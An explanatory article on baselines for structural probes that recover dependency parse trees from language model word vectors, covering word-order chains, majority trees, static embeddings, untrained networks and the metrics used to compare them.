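# Baselines for recovering parse trees from embeddings: word order, single-word vectors and untrained networks

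## Dependency trees, probes and the first baselines

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and predicts text by computing with those vectors. Linguists represent the structure of a sentence with a parse tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. Since 2019 researchers have used small supervised models, called probes, to test whether the vectors contain the tree. A probe takes only the vectors as input, and for some language models it recovers about four in five of the links between words in a hand-annotated corpus.

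A probe can achieve part of that score without any learned syntax. About half of the links in English newspaper text join neighbouring words, so anything that tracks word order can recover those. Many words also play the same role wherever they occur. For example, *the* nearly always depends on a noun shortly after it. Even a network with random weights mixes each word's vector with those of the words around it, and a probe can use this mixture. A baseline is a method that has at least one of these sources of information but no learned syntax, so its score shows how much of a probe's result can be explained without learned syntax.

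### Trees and vectors

The trees here are dependency trees. By the definition of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, one word is the root and has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and a single path runs from the root to each word. One of their examples is *Book me the flight through Houston*. Its root is *Book*, and it has five edges, written here with the head first:

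- Book – me (indirect object)
- Book – flight (object)
- flight – the (determiner)
- flight – Houston (modifier)
- Houston – through (preposition)

A tree over n words has n − 1 edges. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path connecting them. It can differ a good deal from linear distance, which is how many positions apart they are in the sentence. *Book* and *flight* are three positions apart but share an edge, so their tree distance is 1. *Me* and *through* are also three positions apart, but their tree distance is 4.

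Annotation schemes differ in their details. The tree above follows Universal Dependencies, a scheme that covers more than a hundred languages. The older Stanford Dependencies would attach *through* to *flight* and *Houston* to *through*.

The main distinction among embeddings is between static and contextual ones. A static embedding depends only on the word, so *book* has the same vector whether it is a verb or a noun. John Hewitt's online introduction to this research, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, describes a static embedding as a function of one word and a contextual embedding as a function of the whole sentence that returns a vector for every word in it.

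Networks compute contextual vectors in layers. Layer 0 holds the input embeddings, before words are mixed, and each later layer recomputes every word's vector using the others. The first experiments used two models from 2018, both since superseded. ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word in both directions. BERT is a transformer, which mixes all the words of a sentence at once through weighted averages called attention. BERT's layer 0 includes each word's position, while ELMo's is computed from the word's letters, without its position.

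Neither model was trained on parse trees, but both could have picked up some syntax by learning to predict text. Hewitt's example is *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The sentence contains the string *the store was out of food*, but the chef is the one who has run out, and a good guess at the next sentence depends on getting that right. In the parse tree, *chef* is one edge from *was* and *store* is four edges away, so a model that encoded something like those distances would predict text better.

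### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned this idea into a narrow test. They asked whether a linear map exists under which distances between word vectors match distances in the tree. The map is a matrix B, and it is the whole of the probe. For words i and j, with vectors h_i and h_j from one layer of the model, the predicted distance is

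d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

In words: subtract one vector from the other, multiply the difference by B, and add up the squares of the resulting numbers. Where BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the word's vector is the average over the pieces. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only B, so as to minimise

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_(i,j) | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

Here s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in the sentence, and d_T is the true tree distance. A sentence has |s|² ordered pairs of words, so dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from outweighing short ones.

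Some later papers print the formula without the square, including *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* by White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021). Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than plain distance and left the reason open, but geometry explains at least part of it. In the example sentence, *flight* has three neighbours, *Book*, *the* and *Houston*, each one edge from *flight* and two edges from one another. With plain distances, *flight* would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of neighbours, which is impossible for three different points. Squared distances can fit the tree exactly. If every edge has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words d edges apart have a squared distance of exactly d.

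The trained probe predicts a distance between every pair of words. These distances are turned into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words at the lowest total distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from closest to furthest and accepts each one unless it would close a loop. White and colleagues use Prim's algorithm, which grows a single tree by repeatedly adding the shortest edge that connects it to a new word. Barring ties, the two algorithms give the same result. The tree depends only on the order of the distances, so a probe can get every distance somewhat wrong and still produce the right tree.

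Distances have no direction, so the tree built from them has no root. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate depth probe, with its own matrix, to make ‖Bh_i‖² match the number of edges between word i and the root. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root.

The probe is trained on annotated trees, so it could itself contribute to the accuracy. A full matrix B for 1,024-dimensional vectors, the size in ELMo and BERT-large, has about a million adjustable numbers. But accuracy stopped rising once B had 64 or 128 rows, and 64 rows contain only about 65,000 numbers. Even so, Hewitt warns in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe cannot directly show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract.

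### Scores and the chance floor

The main score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of edges in the gold tree (the annotation used as the correct answer) that also appear in the predicted tree, ignoring direction and label. Both trees have n − 1 edges, so UUAS is also the share of predicted edges that are correct, as Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*. Punctuation does not count.

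Parser developers more often report UAS, the unlabelled attachment score, which is the share of words with the correct head. Jurafsky and Martin work through a parse of the Houston sentence that wrongly attaches *me* to *flight* instead of *Book*. Five of the six words have the right head, counting *Book* as the root, so UAS is 5/6. UUAS leaves out the root and counts edges. Four of the five edges are correct, so UUAS is 80%.

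The gap widens when a method finds the right pairs but doesn't identify which word in each pair is the head. Linking each word of the sentence to the next recovers three of the five gold edges (Book–me, the–flight, through–Houston), for a UUAS of 60%. If each word is then made the head of the next one, only *Book* and *me* are attached correctly, and UAS is 2/6. Reversing the direction also gives 2/6. A UUAS and a UAS are therefore never directly comparable, and UUAS is more lenient toward methods that don't identify heads.

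DSpr, the distance Spearman correlation, uses all pairs of words, not just those joined by an edge. For each word, it compares the ranking of the other words by predicted distance with their ranking by true distance. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. Hewitt and Manning average the result over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. The depth probe is scored by root accuracy, which is the share of sentences whose root it identifies, and by NSpr, the rank correlation between predicted and true depths.

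None of this means much without a floor, and for UUAS the floor is easy to derive. Among n words there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and a tree uses n − 1 of them. If a random procedure favours no pair over any other, each pair is in the tree with probability

(n − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

Every gold edge thus has a 2/n chance of appearing in a random tree, so the expected UUAS is also 2/n. For a 20-word sentence that is 10%, or 1.9 of the 19 edges. Bóna, Burghart and Wagner (2025), in *On the intersection of pairs of trees*, reach the same probability by counting. There are n^(n−2) trees on n points, and 2n^(n−3) of them contain any given edge. They also prove that the number of edges two random trees share approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 2 as n grows. So a random guess gets about two edges right on average, whatever the sentence length, and gets none right about one time in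 seven.

Random trees score higher if their edges aren't allowed to cross. Hoover and colleagues drew random trees with this restriction, since English trees rarely have crossing edges, for the 1,700 sentences in section 22 of the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text. Their trees scored 22%. The restriction favours short edges, so the trees contained 34% of the gold edges between neighbouring words but only 10% of the longer ones. The structural probe's spanning tree can have crossing edges, so 2/n is the right random baseline for it. That is roughly 10% on this section, where sentences have about 20 scored edges each.

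### The 2019 experiment

Hewitt and Manning ran their probes on the Penn Treebank, converted to Stanford Dependencies, with the usual training, development and test sections. They chose four baselines meant to "encode features useful for training a parser" without being able to parse.

Linear is the adjacency chain from the example above, which links each word to the next. It controls for the possibility that a model's vectors encode only each word's position, since any model that tracks positions should be able to match it.

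ELMo0 is ELMo's layer 0, which gives each word a static embedding. If a probe could build good trees from these vectors, the identity of the words and the probe's own training would be enough to explain the result. The vectors don't even encode a word's position in the sentence, and the authors expected the probe to fail on them.

Decay0 represents each word by a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence. The word itself has weight 1, its neighbours 1/2, the words beyond them 1/4, and so on, halving with each step. This baseline tests whether averaging the vectors of nearby words is enough to recover parse trees, without a network to combine them.

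Proj0 sends the ELMo0 vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, which has random weights and the same capacity as ELMo's first layer (1,024 dimensions). It therefore rules out the architecture alone as the source of the trees.

Each of the three vector baselines had its own probe, trained on the same trees as the probes for ELMo and BERT, so the baselines could also benefit from whatever a probe can learn from annotated trees. In the test-set results below, the number after each model's name is the layer.

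| Method | UUAS (%) | Root accuracy (%) | DSpr | NSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.9 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo1 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

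Hewitt and Manning concluded from these figures that linear maps that recover syntax trees exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines". They argued that the probe had not simply learned to parse from any informative set of vectors, because ELMo0 fell far below the chain and Decay0 beat it by less than three points. Proj0 scored 11 points above the chain, but when they examined its trees, they found mostly small departures from the chain.

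The claim holds as a comparison, since every trained model beats every baseline on all four scores, but taken literally it is too strong. Proj0, the untrained network, has a DSpr of 0.73 against 0.86 for BERT-large 15, and nearly three quarters of its UUAS. In a 20-word sentence, chance gets about 2 of the 19 edges right, Linear 9, Proj0 11 and BERT-large between 15 and 16. Training therefore adds about four edges over the untrained network. That is a substantial improvement, but much smaller than the gap between BERT-large's UUAS of 82.5 and the 10% expected by chance.

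The ranking of the baselines also depends on the metric. ELMo0 has the lowest UUAS in the table but finds the root in more than half the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and a static vector is enough to tell a verb from a noun. Linear does reasonably well on edges but rarely finds the root, since English sentences seldom open with their main verb. A root accuracy near 90% should therefore be compared with the baseline scores of 54.3% or 64.4% rather than Linear's 2.9%.

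Proj0 matches ELMo's architecture, but the table has no untrained BERT. ELMo1's lead of 17.2 points over Proj0 is therefore between networks with the same architecture, while BERT-large's lead of 22.7 points combines the effect of training with the differences between a transformer and a recurrent network.

Below, a gain is a trained network's score minus that of a named baseline. Gains are meaningful only when both scores use the same data and metric. For example, White and colleagues applied the linear probe to the final layer of a multilingual BERT and obtained a UUAS of 57.96 on an English treebank from Universal Dependencies. That is lower than Proj0's 59.8, but it does not show that random weights beat training, because the treebank, annotation scheme, model and layer all differ.

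Researchers still use the 2019 procedure. Diego-Simón and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, language models with seven billion parameters, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows it with a 64-row matrix. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, by Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), comes closest to rerunning the original experiment. They trained 64-row probes on the same treebank for five models and took the best point in each network. On section 22, UUAS peaked at 81.5 for BERT-base, 78.8 for DeBERTa-v3, 78.3 for GPT-J, 77.6 for GPT-2 and 76.2 for ModernBERT. BERT-base scored highest even though GPT-J has some fifty times as many parameters and ModernBERT is the most recent of the five. Hoover and colleagues measured 49% for the adjacency chain on the same section, so the gain over word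 order is about 27 points for ModernBERT and 32 for BERT-base.

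## Trees guessed from word order alone

The adjacency chain links the n − 1 pairs of neighbouring words in an n-word sentence. It uses no vectors or training, and it gives the same tree to any two sentences of the same length. Its UUAS is the share of gold edges with a linear distance of 1, which was 48.9% on Hewitt and Manning's test set.

The chain's score can depend on whether punctuation is removed before the chain is built. In *She left, smiling*, the parse tree links *left* to both *She* and *smiling*. If the comma takes up a position, the chain links *left* to the comma instead of *smiling*, and UUAS is 50%. Deleting the comma first raises the score to 100%. Both procedures exclude punctuation from scoring, so two papers can follow that rule and still report different chain scores for the same treebank.

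### Why half the edges are so short

Chance would put far fewer edges between neighbours. Suppose someone shuffles the words of a sentence but keeps its tree. Of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions, n − d are d apart, so an edge has length d with probability

p(d) = (n − d) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

*The distribution of syntactic dependency distances* (Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2022) uses this formula as its null model. For neighbours, the formula gives 2/n, the same as the chance floor for a random tree. In a shuffled 20-word sentence, 10% of the edges would join neighbours and the average edge would be seven words long.

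When the null model was compared with several other curves on parallel texts in 20 languages, the best curve for every language had two parts. The share of edges drops quickly over the first four or five words of distance, then more slowly. The slower drop raises the mean edge length. If half of all edges had length 1 and the share halved with each further word of distance, the mean would be 2 and only 3% of edges would be longer than five words. In Chinese treebanks, 50% to 60% of edges join neighbouring words, but a minority of long edges raises the mean to 2.84.

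Eisner and Smith (2005), in *Parsing with Soft and Hard Constraints on Dependency Length*, attribute the short edges to three tendencies in word order. A word tends to have few modifying phrases on either side, longer phrases come further from the word, and most of each phrase falls on the far side of its head, away from the word it modifies. For example, English puts *taller* next to the noun in both *a taller politician* and *a politician taller than all her rivals*. They suggest that such sentences are easier to produce and understand because a speaker or listener can drop a word from working memory after linking it to its dependents.

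The share of edges that join neighbouring words cannot get close to 100% in ordinary text. A word has at most two neighbours, so a verb with a subject, an object and an adverb must have at least one longer edge. In *the old flight*, both *the* and *old* depend on *flight*, but only *old* is next to it.

Edge length is informative enough to improve a parser. Eisner and Smith's simplest English parser, which saw only parts of speech, found the right head for 62.2% of words. Adding a factor for how common each edge length is in each direction raised this to 70.6%. The same change raised accuracy from 49.3% to 58.0% in Chinese, but by only a point in German. Their best English parser improved by 1.4 points, probably because it already captured much of the preference for short edges indirectly.

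The chain's score also depends on the annotation scheme. In *Book me the flight through Houston*, it recovers three of the five edges under Universal Dependencies, which links *flight* to *Houston*, but four under the Stanford scheme, which links *flight* to *through*. Partly because of such differences, *Memory limitations are hidden in grammar* (2019) measured dependency lengths on each of 30 treebanks under two schemes that attach prepositions and conjunctions differently. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the chain's UUAS is only 39.9% on the English part of PUD, a set of 1,000 sentences annotated in Universal Dependencies. The annotation scheme probably helps explain this low score.

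### Three baselines with similar names

Papers report at least three kinds of word-order baseline, and their names overlap. The adjacency chain has no direction, and its score is UUAS.

A directed chain also assigns each word a head, which is the next word in the right chain and the previous word in the left chain. The metric for directed chains is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS).

The right-branching tree is a constituency tree, which divides a sentence into nested phrases instead of linking pairs of words. In a right-branching tree, every phrase consists of one word followed by a phrase containing the rest of the sentence. Its score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of gold phrases found). For the Houston sentence, the right-branching tree has five phrases of two or more words. Three of them are correct: the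 whole sentence, *the flight through Houston* and *through Houston*. The gold tree has these three and one more, *the flight*. Precision is therefore 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 67%.

The table gives standard figures for English. The first number is from Hewitt and Manning, and the others are from Wu and colleagues. WSJ10 is a set of 7,422 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words.

| Baseline | Metric | WSJ test set | WSJ10 | PUD |
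|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency chain | UUAS | 48.9 | – | 39.9 |
| Right chain | UAS | – | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Left chain | UAS | – | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Right-branching tree | F1 | 39.8 | 56.7 | – |
| Left-branching tree | F1 | 9.0 | 19.6 | – |

Wu and colleagues gave every dependency method the correct root. One word per sentence is therefore always correct, which accounts for about five points of UAS in a 20-word sentence and at least ten in WSJ10. This explains part of the right chain's higher score on the short sentences.

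The right chain does much better than the left chain because English determiners, adjectives and auxiliaries usually come before their heads. So do prepositions under Universal Dependencies. Under the Stanford scheme, the preposition is itself the head of its noun, so the left chain gets *through Houston* right instead.

A survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, shows how easily these scores are confused. It gives a "right-branching baseline" of 35.08% UAS on PUD, which is evidently the right chain and not a constituency tree. It also lists the structural probe's 82.5% for BERT-large as UAS, though it notes that the score ignores direction. The two numbers differ in metric, treebank and annotation scheme, so the 47-point difference between them is not a valid measure of the probe's gain. Against the adjacency chain on the probe's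 own test set, the gain is 33.6 points.

### Languages whose heads come last

Reversing the word order of every sentence in a treebank would not change the linear distances between words, so the adjacency chain would keep its UUAS. The left and right chains would swap scores, as would the left- and right-branching trees. Left-branching baselines are therefore weak because of English word order, and a paper that uses only the right-branching baseline in another language may be using the weaker of the two.

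Real head-final languages are not mirror images of English, though. As Eisner and Smith note, many languages put the verb after both subject and object, although a verb in the middle would give shorter dependencies. In a clause with a one-word subject and a one-word object, the adjacency chain recovers both edges if the verb is in the middle, but only one if the verb is last, because it then links the subject to the object. The right chain gets one of the two dependents right in either order, while the left chain gets one right when the verb is in the middle and none when it is last.

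If every head in a language followed its dependents, the left chain would get nothing right except a root it was given. The right chain would recover every edge the adjacency chain does, so ignoring direction would no longer help.

A trained model's lead over such baselines also varies by language. Limisiewicz and Mareček describe a 2020 experiment by Chi, Hewitt and Manning, who trained structural probes on a multilingual BERT in some languages and tested them in others. The probes always beat both a word-order baseline and a network with random weights. In the hardest setting, where the probes were trained on one language and tested on another, the smallest lead was 6.9 points, for Chinese.

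### The best guess for each sentence length

Another tree that ignores the words may be more accurate than the adjacency chain. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) added a stronger baseline, the majority tree. For each sentence length n, they drew a graph with one node per position and weighted every pair of positions by the number of n-word training sentences whose gold tree links them. They predicted the graph's maximum spanning tree, the tree with the largest total weight, for every test sentence of n words. They used the adjacency chain for sentences longer than 40 words because too few training sentences were that long.

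A made-up example shows how the two can differ. Suppose that 40 out of 100 three-word sentences are like *Dogs chase cats*, which links word 1 to word 2 and word 2 to word 3. The other 60 are like *She has left*, where both *She* and *has* depend on *left*. The weights are then:

- positions 1 and 2: 40
- positions 2 and 3: 100
- positions 1 and 3: 60

The majority tree takes the two heaviest edges and recovers 160 of the 200 gold edges, or 80%. The chain recovers 140, or 70%.

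No method that uses only word positions and sentence length can beat the majority tree's UUAS on the sentences used for the counts. Such a method gives every sentence of length n the same tree. The number of gold edges it gets right across those sentences equals the total weight of the edges in that tree, and the majority tree has the largest total because it is the maximum spanning tree. Picking among several trees at random doesn't help, because the expected score is an average of the trees' scores.

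The bound is only approximate on new sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell divided 9,444 training sentences among all the lengths, so some of their counts must have been noisy. The guarantee also doesn't hold above 40 words, where they switched to the chain. The argument applies only to UUAS. DSpr depends on the distances between all pairs of words, and the tree with the most correct edges may not rank those distances best.

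Even so, the majority tree was a strong baseline on DSpr. On ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, a structural probe on BERT-large beat it by only 0.078, and one on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, by 0.074. On Hewitt and Manning's newspaper text, BERT-large had beaten the adjacency chain by 0.28. The treebanks differ as well as the baselines, so the smaller lead is not all due to the majority tree. The chain scored almost the same on both treebanks (0.584 on the web text and 0.58 on the newspaper text).

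Hall Maudslay and Cotterell link the baseline's strength to how little information an undirected, unlabelled tree contains. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation labels of Universal Dependencies raises the number to over a billion, which makes it harder to score well by guessing a common tree.

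### Vectors that contain only positions

A structural probe can produce the same kind of guess if its input vectors encode nothing but position. Represent word i by i ones followed by zeros. In a five-word sentence, the second word is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the fifth is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). They differ by 1 in three places, so their squared distance is 3, which is also their linear distance. In general,

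‖h_i − h_j‖² = |i − j|

If the probe's matrix B is the identity, it leaves the vectors unchanged. Every pair of neighbours then has a predicted distance of 1, and every other pair has a distance of at least 2. Kruskal's algorithm therefore adds the n − 1 neighbouring pairs first. These pairs connect all the words without forming a loop, so the spanning tree is the adjacency chain. A usable record of word order is thus all a network has to provide for a UUAS of about 49% on newspaper text.

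Training B on gold trees can improve on this. If b_k is the k-th column of B, the predicted distance between positions i and j, with i before j, is

‖b_(i+1) + … + b_j‖²

The columns can point in different directions, so the probe can be trained, for example, to put the first word closer to the third than to the second. But it predicts the same distance for a given pair of positions in every sentence, so it gives the same tree to every sentence of a given length, and the majority-tree bound applies to it. The probe is more constrained than the majority tree because its predicted distances cannot depend on sentence length, since position 3 has the same vector in a five-word sentence as in a 50-word one.

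In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues used a noisy version of this baseline, setting the distance between two words to |i − j| plus a small random number. If the random numbers differ by less than 1, neighbouring words are still the closest pairs and the tree is still the adjacency chain. Larger noise lets in some longer edges and should usually lower the score, so the plain chain is the safer comparison. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that trained probes on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B did far better than their noisy baseline. However, Vigneaux and colleagues found in five models that a trained probe's accuracy also falls steeply over the first few words of distance.

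### Parsing without a trained probe

Word order has proved hardest to beat for methods that read trees directly from a network. A trained probe can learn from thousands of gold trees that English often links neighbouring words. A method that reads trees directly doesn't have this information, while the person who picks the right chain as a baseline already knows which direction suits English.

Perturbed Masking, the method of Wu and colleagues, measures how much each word affects BERT's representation of every other word. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so it can process a sentence with gaps. To find the effect of *flight* on *the*, the method masks *the* and records BERT's vector at that position. It then masks *flight* as well, records the vector again, and takes the distance between the two vectors as the effect. Repeating this for every ordered pair of words gives a table of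 effects, and a standard algorithm finds the highest-scoring tree in it. No part of the procedure is trained on parse trees.

The best version reached a UAS of 58.6% on WSJ10 and 41.7% on PUD, which is 9.1 and 6.7 points above the right chain, a rule that attaches each word to the next. An untrained BERT scored 16.9% and 10.2% with the same procedure. Training thus adds over 30 points on PUD, but most of that gain only brings the method up to the level of the right chain.

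The lead over the right chain also depends on the choice of tree algorithm. The best version used Eisner's algorithm, which forbids crossing edges. With the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which allows them, UAS on PUD fell to 33.2%, below the right chain's 35.0%. Hoover and colleagues' random trees showed that forbidding crossing edges favours short ones, so Eisner's algorithm itself contributes some information about English. The untrained BERT's low score shows that this constraint alone is not enough to produce a high score.

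Wu and colleagues concluded that the dependencies their method recovered were mostly simple, local ones. They also argued that UAS is unfair to BERT, because some of its errors are reasonable alternative analyses. In *It closed on Sunday*, their method made *on* the head of *Sunday*, while the annotation makes *Sunday* the head of *on*. On PUD, the lead over the right chain grew to 12.2 points in UUAS (52.1% against 39.9%) and to 28.4 points in neutral edge direction, a score that also accepts a word's gold child or grandparent as its head. So BERT's trees are further from the chain than UAS suggests. But the largest lead comes from the most lenient metric, which is lenient about the very choices on which annotation schemes disagree.

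The method had even less of an advantage on constituency trees. Wu and colleagues split each sentence repeatedly, each time at the point that best separated groups of words with strong effects on one another. Their parser's F1 was 42.1% on the newspaper test set, against 39.8% for the right-branching tree. On WSJ10 it was 58.0%, against 56.7%. The parser had a built-in preference for right-branching trees, to match earlier systems, and its test-set score dropped by 0.9 points without it.

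The breakdown by phrase type on the test set is more informative. BERT's trees contained 44.6% of the noun phrases, compared with 25.0% for the right-branching tree, but only 47.0% of the verb phrases, compared with 71.8%. Wu and colleagues highlight that BERT's trees contained 51.9% of the subordinate clauses, 3.4 times the share found by an earlier unsupervised parser. The right-branching tree contains 68.8% of them, because English clauses often run to the end of the sentence.

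Limisiewicz and Mareček describe a 2019 study by Raganato and Tiedemann that built trees from the attention heads of several translation models. Each transformer layer has several heads, and each head assigns every word a weight for every word in the sentence. The study computed a maximum spanning tree from each head's weights and used the gold root to set the directions. Most heads scored below the right chain, which reached 35.08% on PUD. The best head, in the fifth layer of an English-to-Chinese model, reached 38.87%. Each model had 48 heads, so picking the best one probably explains part of its 3.8-point lead.

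Limisiewicz and Mareček object that this test assumes one attention head could encode a whole tree, when attention heads may specialise in particular relations. For testing relations one at a time, the baseline is instead a fixed offset, which predicts that a word's syntactic head is always the same number of positions away in the same direction. The best offset is chosen separately for each relation. For English determiners it is one word to the right, which is correct for *the flight* and wrong for *the old flight*. The baseline's score is the share of a relation's edges that have its most common offset. Using an offset of one word to the right for every relation gives the right chain again. An attention head that always put its largest weight on the next word would match the right chain, whatever the syntax of the sentence.

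In 2019, Clark et al. and Htut et al. each compared BERT's attention heads with word-order baselines. Both found heads that clearly beat word order on particular relations, but no single head that parsed whole sentences much better than a simple word-order rule. Estimates of how many heads are syntactic therefore vary with whether heads are scored on whole trees or on separate relations. In the survey's table, they range from at most 8% in Raganato and Tiedemann's translation models, where a head had to produce a whole tree, to 46% in a 2020 study of BERT that scored relations separately.

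More recently, Diego-Simón and colleagues computed spanning trees from squared distances between a model's raw vectors, without a trained probe's matrix B. These trees were much less accurate than those of trained probes on ordinary text. The exception was the inner clause of sentences such as *The cat that the fox chases moves*, where the raw distances linked the subject to its verb as reliably as the trained probes did. They attribute this to *fox* and *chases* being next to each other, so the adjacency chain always recovers the edge.

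## Trees guessed from single-word vectors

ELMo0, the static baseline in the 2019 experiment, found far fewer edges than the adjacency chain but far more roots. This is because a static embedding contains only the word's identity, while the chain uses only word order.

### What a word's identity reveals

Many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, which narrows their place in a tree. *The* is a determiner, so it almost certainly depends on a noun and has no dependents. *Chased* is a verb, so it may well be the root.

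Spelling alone provides much of this information. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) tested the word layer of a four-layer relative of ELMo on analogies. The layer solved 74.2% of the grammatical ones (*bird* is to *birds* as *goat* is to *goats*) but only 11.5% of the ones about meaning (*Athens* is to *Greece* as *Oslo* is to *Norway*). A simple record of each word's letter sequences solved 72.3% of the grammatical analogies.

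*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) measured what a linear probe can extract from fastText, a widely used set of static embeddings. The probe identified the right part of speech for 62.8% of words and the right relation to the head for 41.7%. But it explained only 3% of the variation in word depth in the tree and about 1% of the variation in word position in the sentence.

The depth result is compatible with ELMo0's NSpr of 0.56 because the two scores measure different things. A noun's exact depth is hard to predict from its static vector, since the noun might be two edges from the root in a short sentence and six in a long one, and the vector contains almost no information about the sentence's length. NSpr only compares words within a sentence, so placing verbs nearer the root than nouns, and nouns nearer than articles, helps a great deal.

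The root is even easier to find because it is usually a verb, but ELMo0's root accuracy is only 54.3%. Sentences with several verbs probably account for many of the errors. For example, *went* has the same vector in *The chef went home* and *The chef who went home slept*, but it is the root only in the first.

However, a probe on ELMo0 finds only 26.8% of the edges (UUAS). Decay0, which averages in the vectors of nearby words, has the same root accuracy and NSpr as ELMo0 but almost twice its UUAS. Information about nearby words thus helps a probe find edges but not the root.

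ELMo0's DSpr of 0.44 is less dismal than its UUAS, and depth probably explains this too. The tree distance between two words is

d_T(i, j) = depth(i) + depth(j) − 2 × depth(a)

where a is the lowest word in the tree that lies above both, or is one of them. Words that are usually deep are therefore usually far from most other words. A probe can rank many distances correctly on that basis without identifying a single edge.

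### Why repeated words get linked

A word's static vector is the same for every occurrence of the word. In *the dog chased the cat*, the gold edges are the–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat and the–cat, so the two articles are four edges apart. Both are in lower case here because ELMo computes its vectors from letters, and a capital would change them. Their vectors are therefore identical, and the difference between them is zero. Multiplying that difference by B still gives zero, so training cannot separate them. Kruskal's algorithm starts with the closest pair and therefore always links the two articles.

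Similar words have a milder form of the same problem. *Dog* and *cat* have similar vectors, and a linear map tends to keep such vectors close together. Suppose a trained probe predicts these distances:

- the – the: 0
- dog – cat: 0.5
- the – either noun: 1
- chased – either noun: 1.5
- chased – the: 3

Kruskal's algorithm first adds the edges *the*–*the* and *dog*–*cat*, which are both wrong. It then joins an article to a noun. Four such pairs tie at distance 1 and two of them are gold edges, so a random choice is right half the time. Another article–noun edge would close a loop, so the algorithm finishes by linking *chased* to one of the nouns, which is correct either way. On average the tree has 1.5 of the four gold edges (37.5%), compared with three (75%) for the adjacency chain.

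Repeated words alone cannot explain ELMo0's low score, though. If a sentence of n words contains v different ones, n − v edges of the spanning tree join copies of the same word. The other v − 1 edges could all be right. A 20-word sentence with 17 different words could still get 16 of its 19 edges right, or 84%, whereas ELMo0 gets about five.

The lack of word order is a bigger problem. Rearranging a sentence doesn't change the predicted distances between its words, so apart from ties, *the big dog chased the cat* and *the dog chased the big cat* get the same tree. The training objective makes this worse because it covers every pair of words. A sentence with three phrases like *the dog* contains nine pairs of an article and a noun, but only three of them are edges. The articles all have the same vector, so the probe does best by predicting a typical distance for these pairs, which is well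 above 1.

### Word and position together

BERT's layer 0 is a different baseline because BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer of attention. The two articles in the example therefore have different vectors. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used layer 0 of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa as baselines because each vector reflects only one word and its position.

Some transformers, including GPT-J and ModernBERT, have no position information in layer 0. Vigneaux and colleagues describe how these two models add position only inside the attention calculation, through a method called rotary encoding. Their layer 0 is therefore purely static, like ELMo's. A layer 0 baseline may or may not include word order, depending on the model.

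Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also built a word-and-position baseline from separate parts. They joined a fastText vector of 300 numbers end to end with a BERT position vector of 768, which gave 1,068 numbers per word. Let w_i be the fastText vector of word i and p_i its position vector. The probe's matrix B then splits into a part W that multiplies the word vector and a part P that multiplies the position vector, and the predicted distance is

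‖W(w_i − w_j)‖² + ‖P(p_i − p_j)‖² + 2 [W(w_i − w_j)] · [P(p_i − p_j)]

The word term is what a static probe would predict, and the position term is what a probe on positions alone would predict. The last term, the order term, changes sign if the two words swap places, so the probe can treat *the dog* differently from *dog the*.

In the table below, the word terms for *the dog chased the cat* are the static distances given earlier. The position term is 2 for each step between the words. For pairs of an article and another word, the order term is −0.75 per step if the article comes first and +0.75 per step if it comes second. The numbers are invented, but a linear probe could produce them.

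| Pair | Word term | Position term | Order term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first *the* – dog | 1 | 2 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| second *the* – cat | 1 | 2 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| dog – chased | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| chased – cat | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 |
| first *the* – chased | 3 | 4 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| chased – second *the* | 3 | 2 | +0.75 | 5.75 |
| first *the* – second *the* | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
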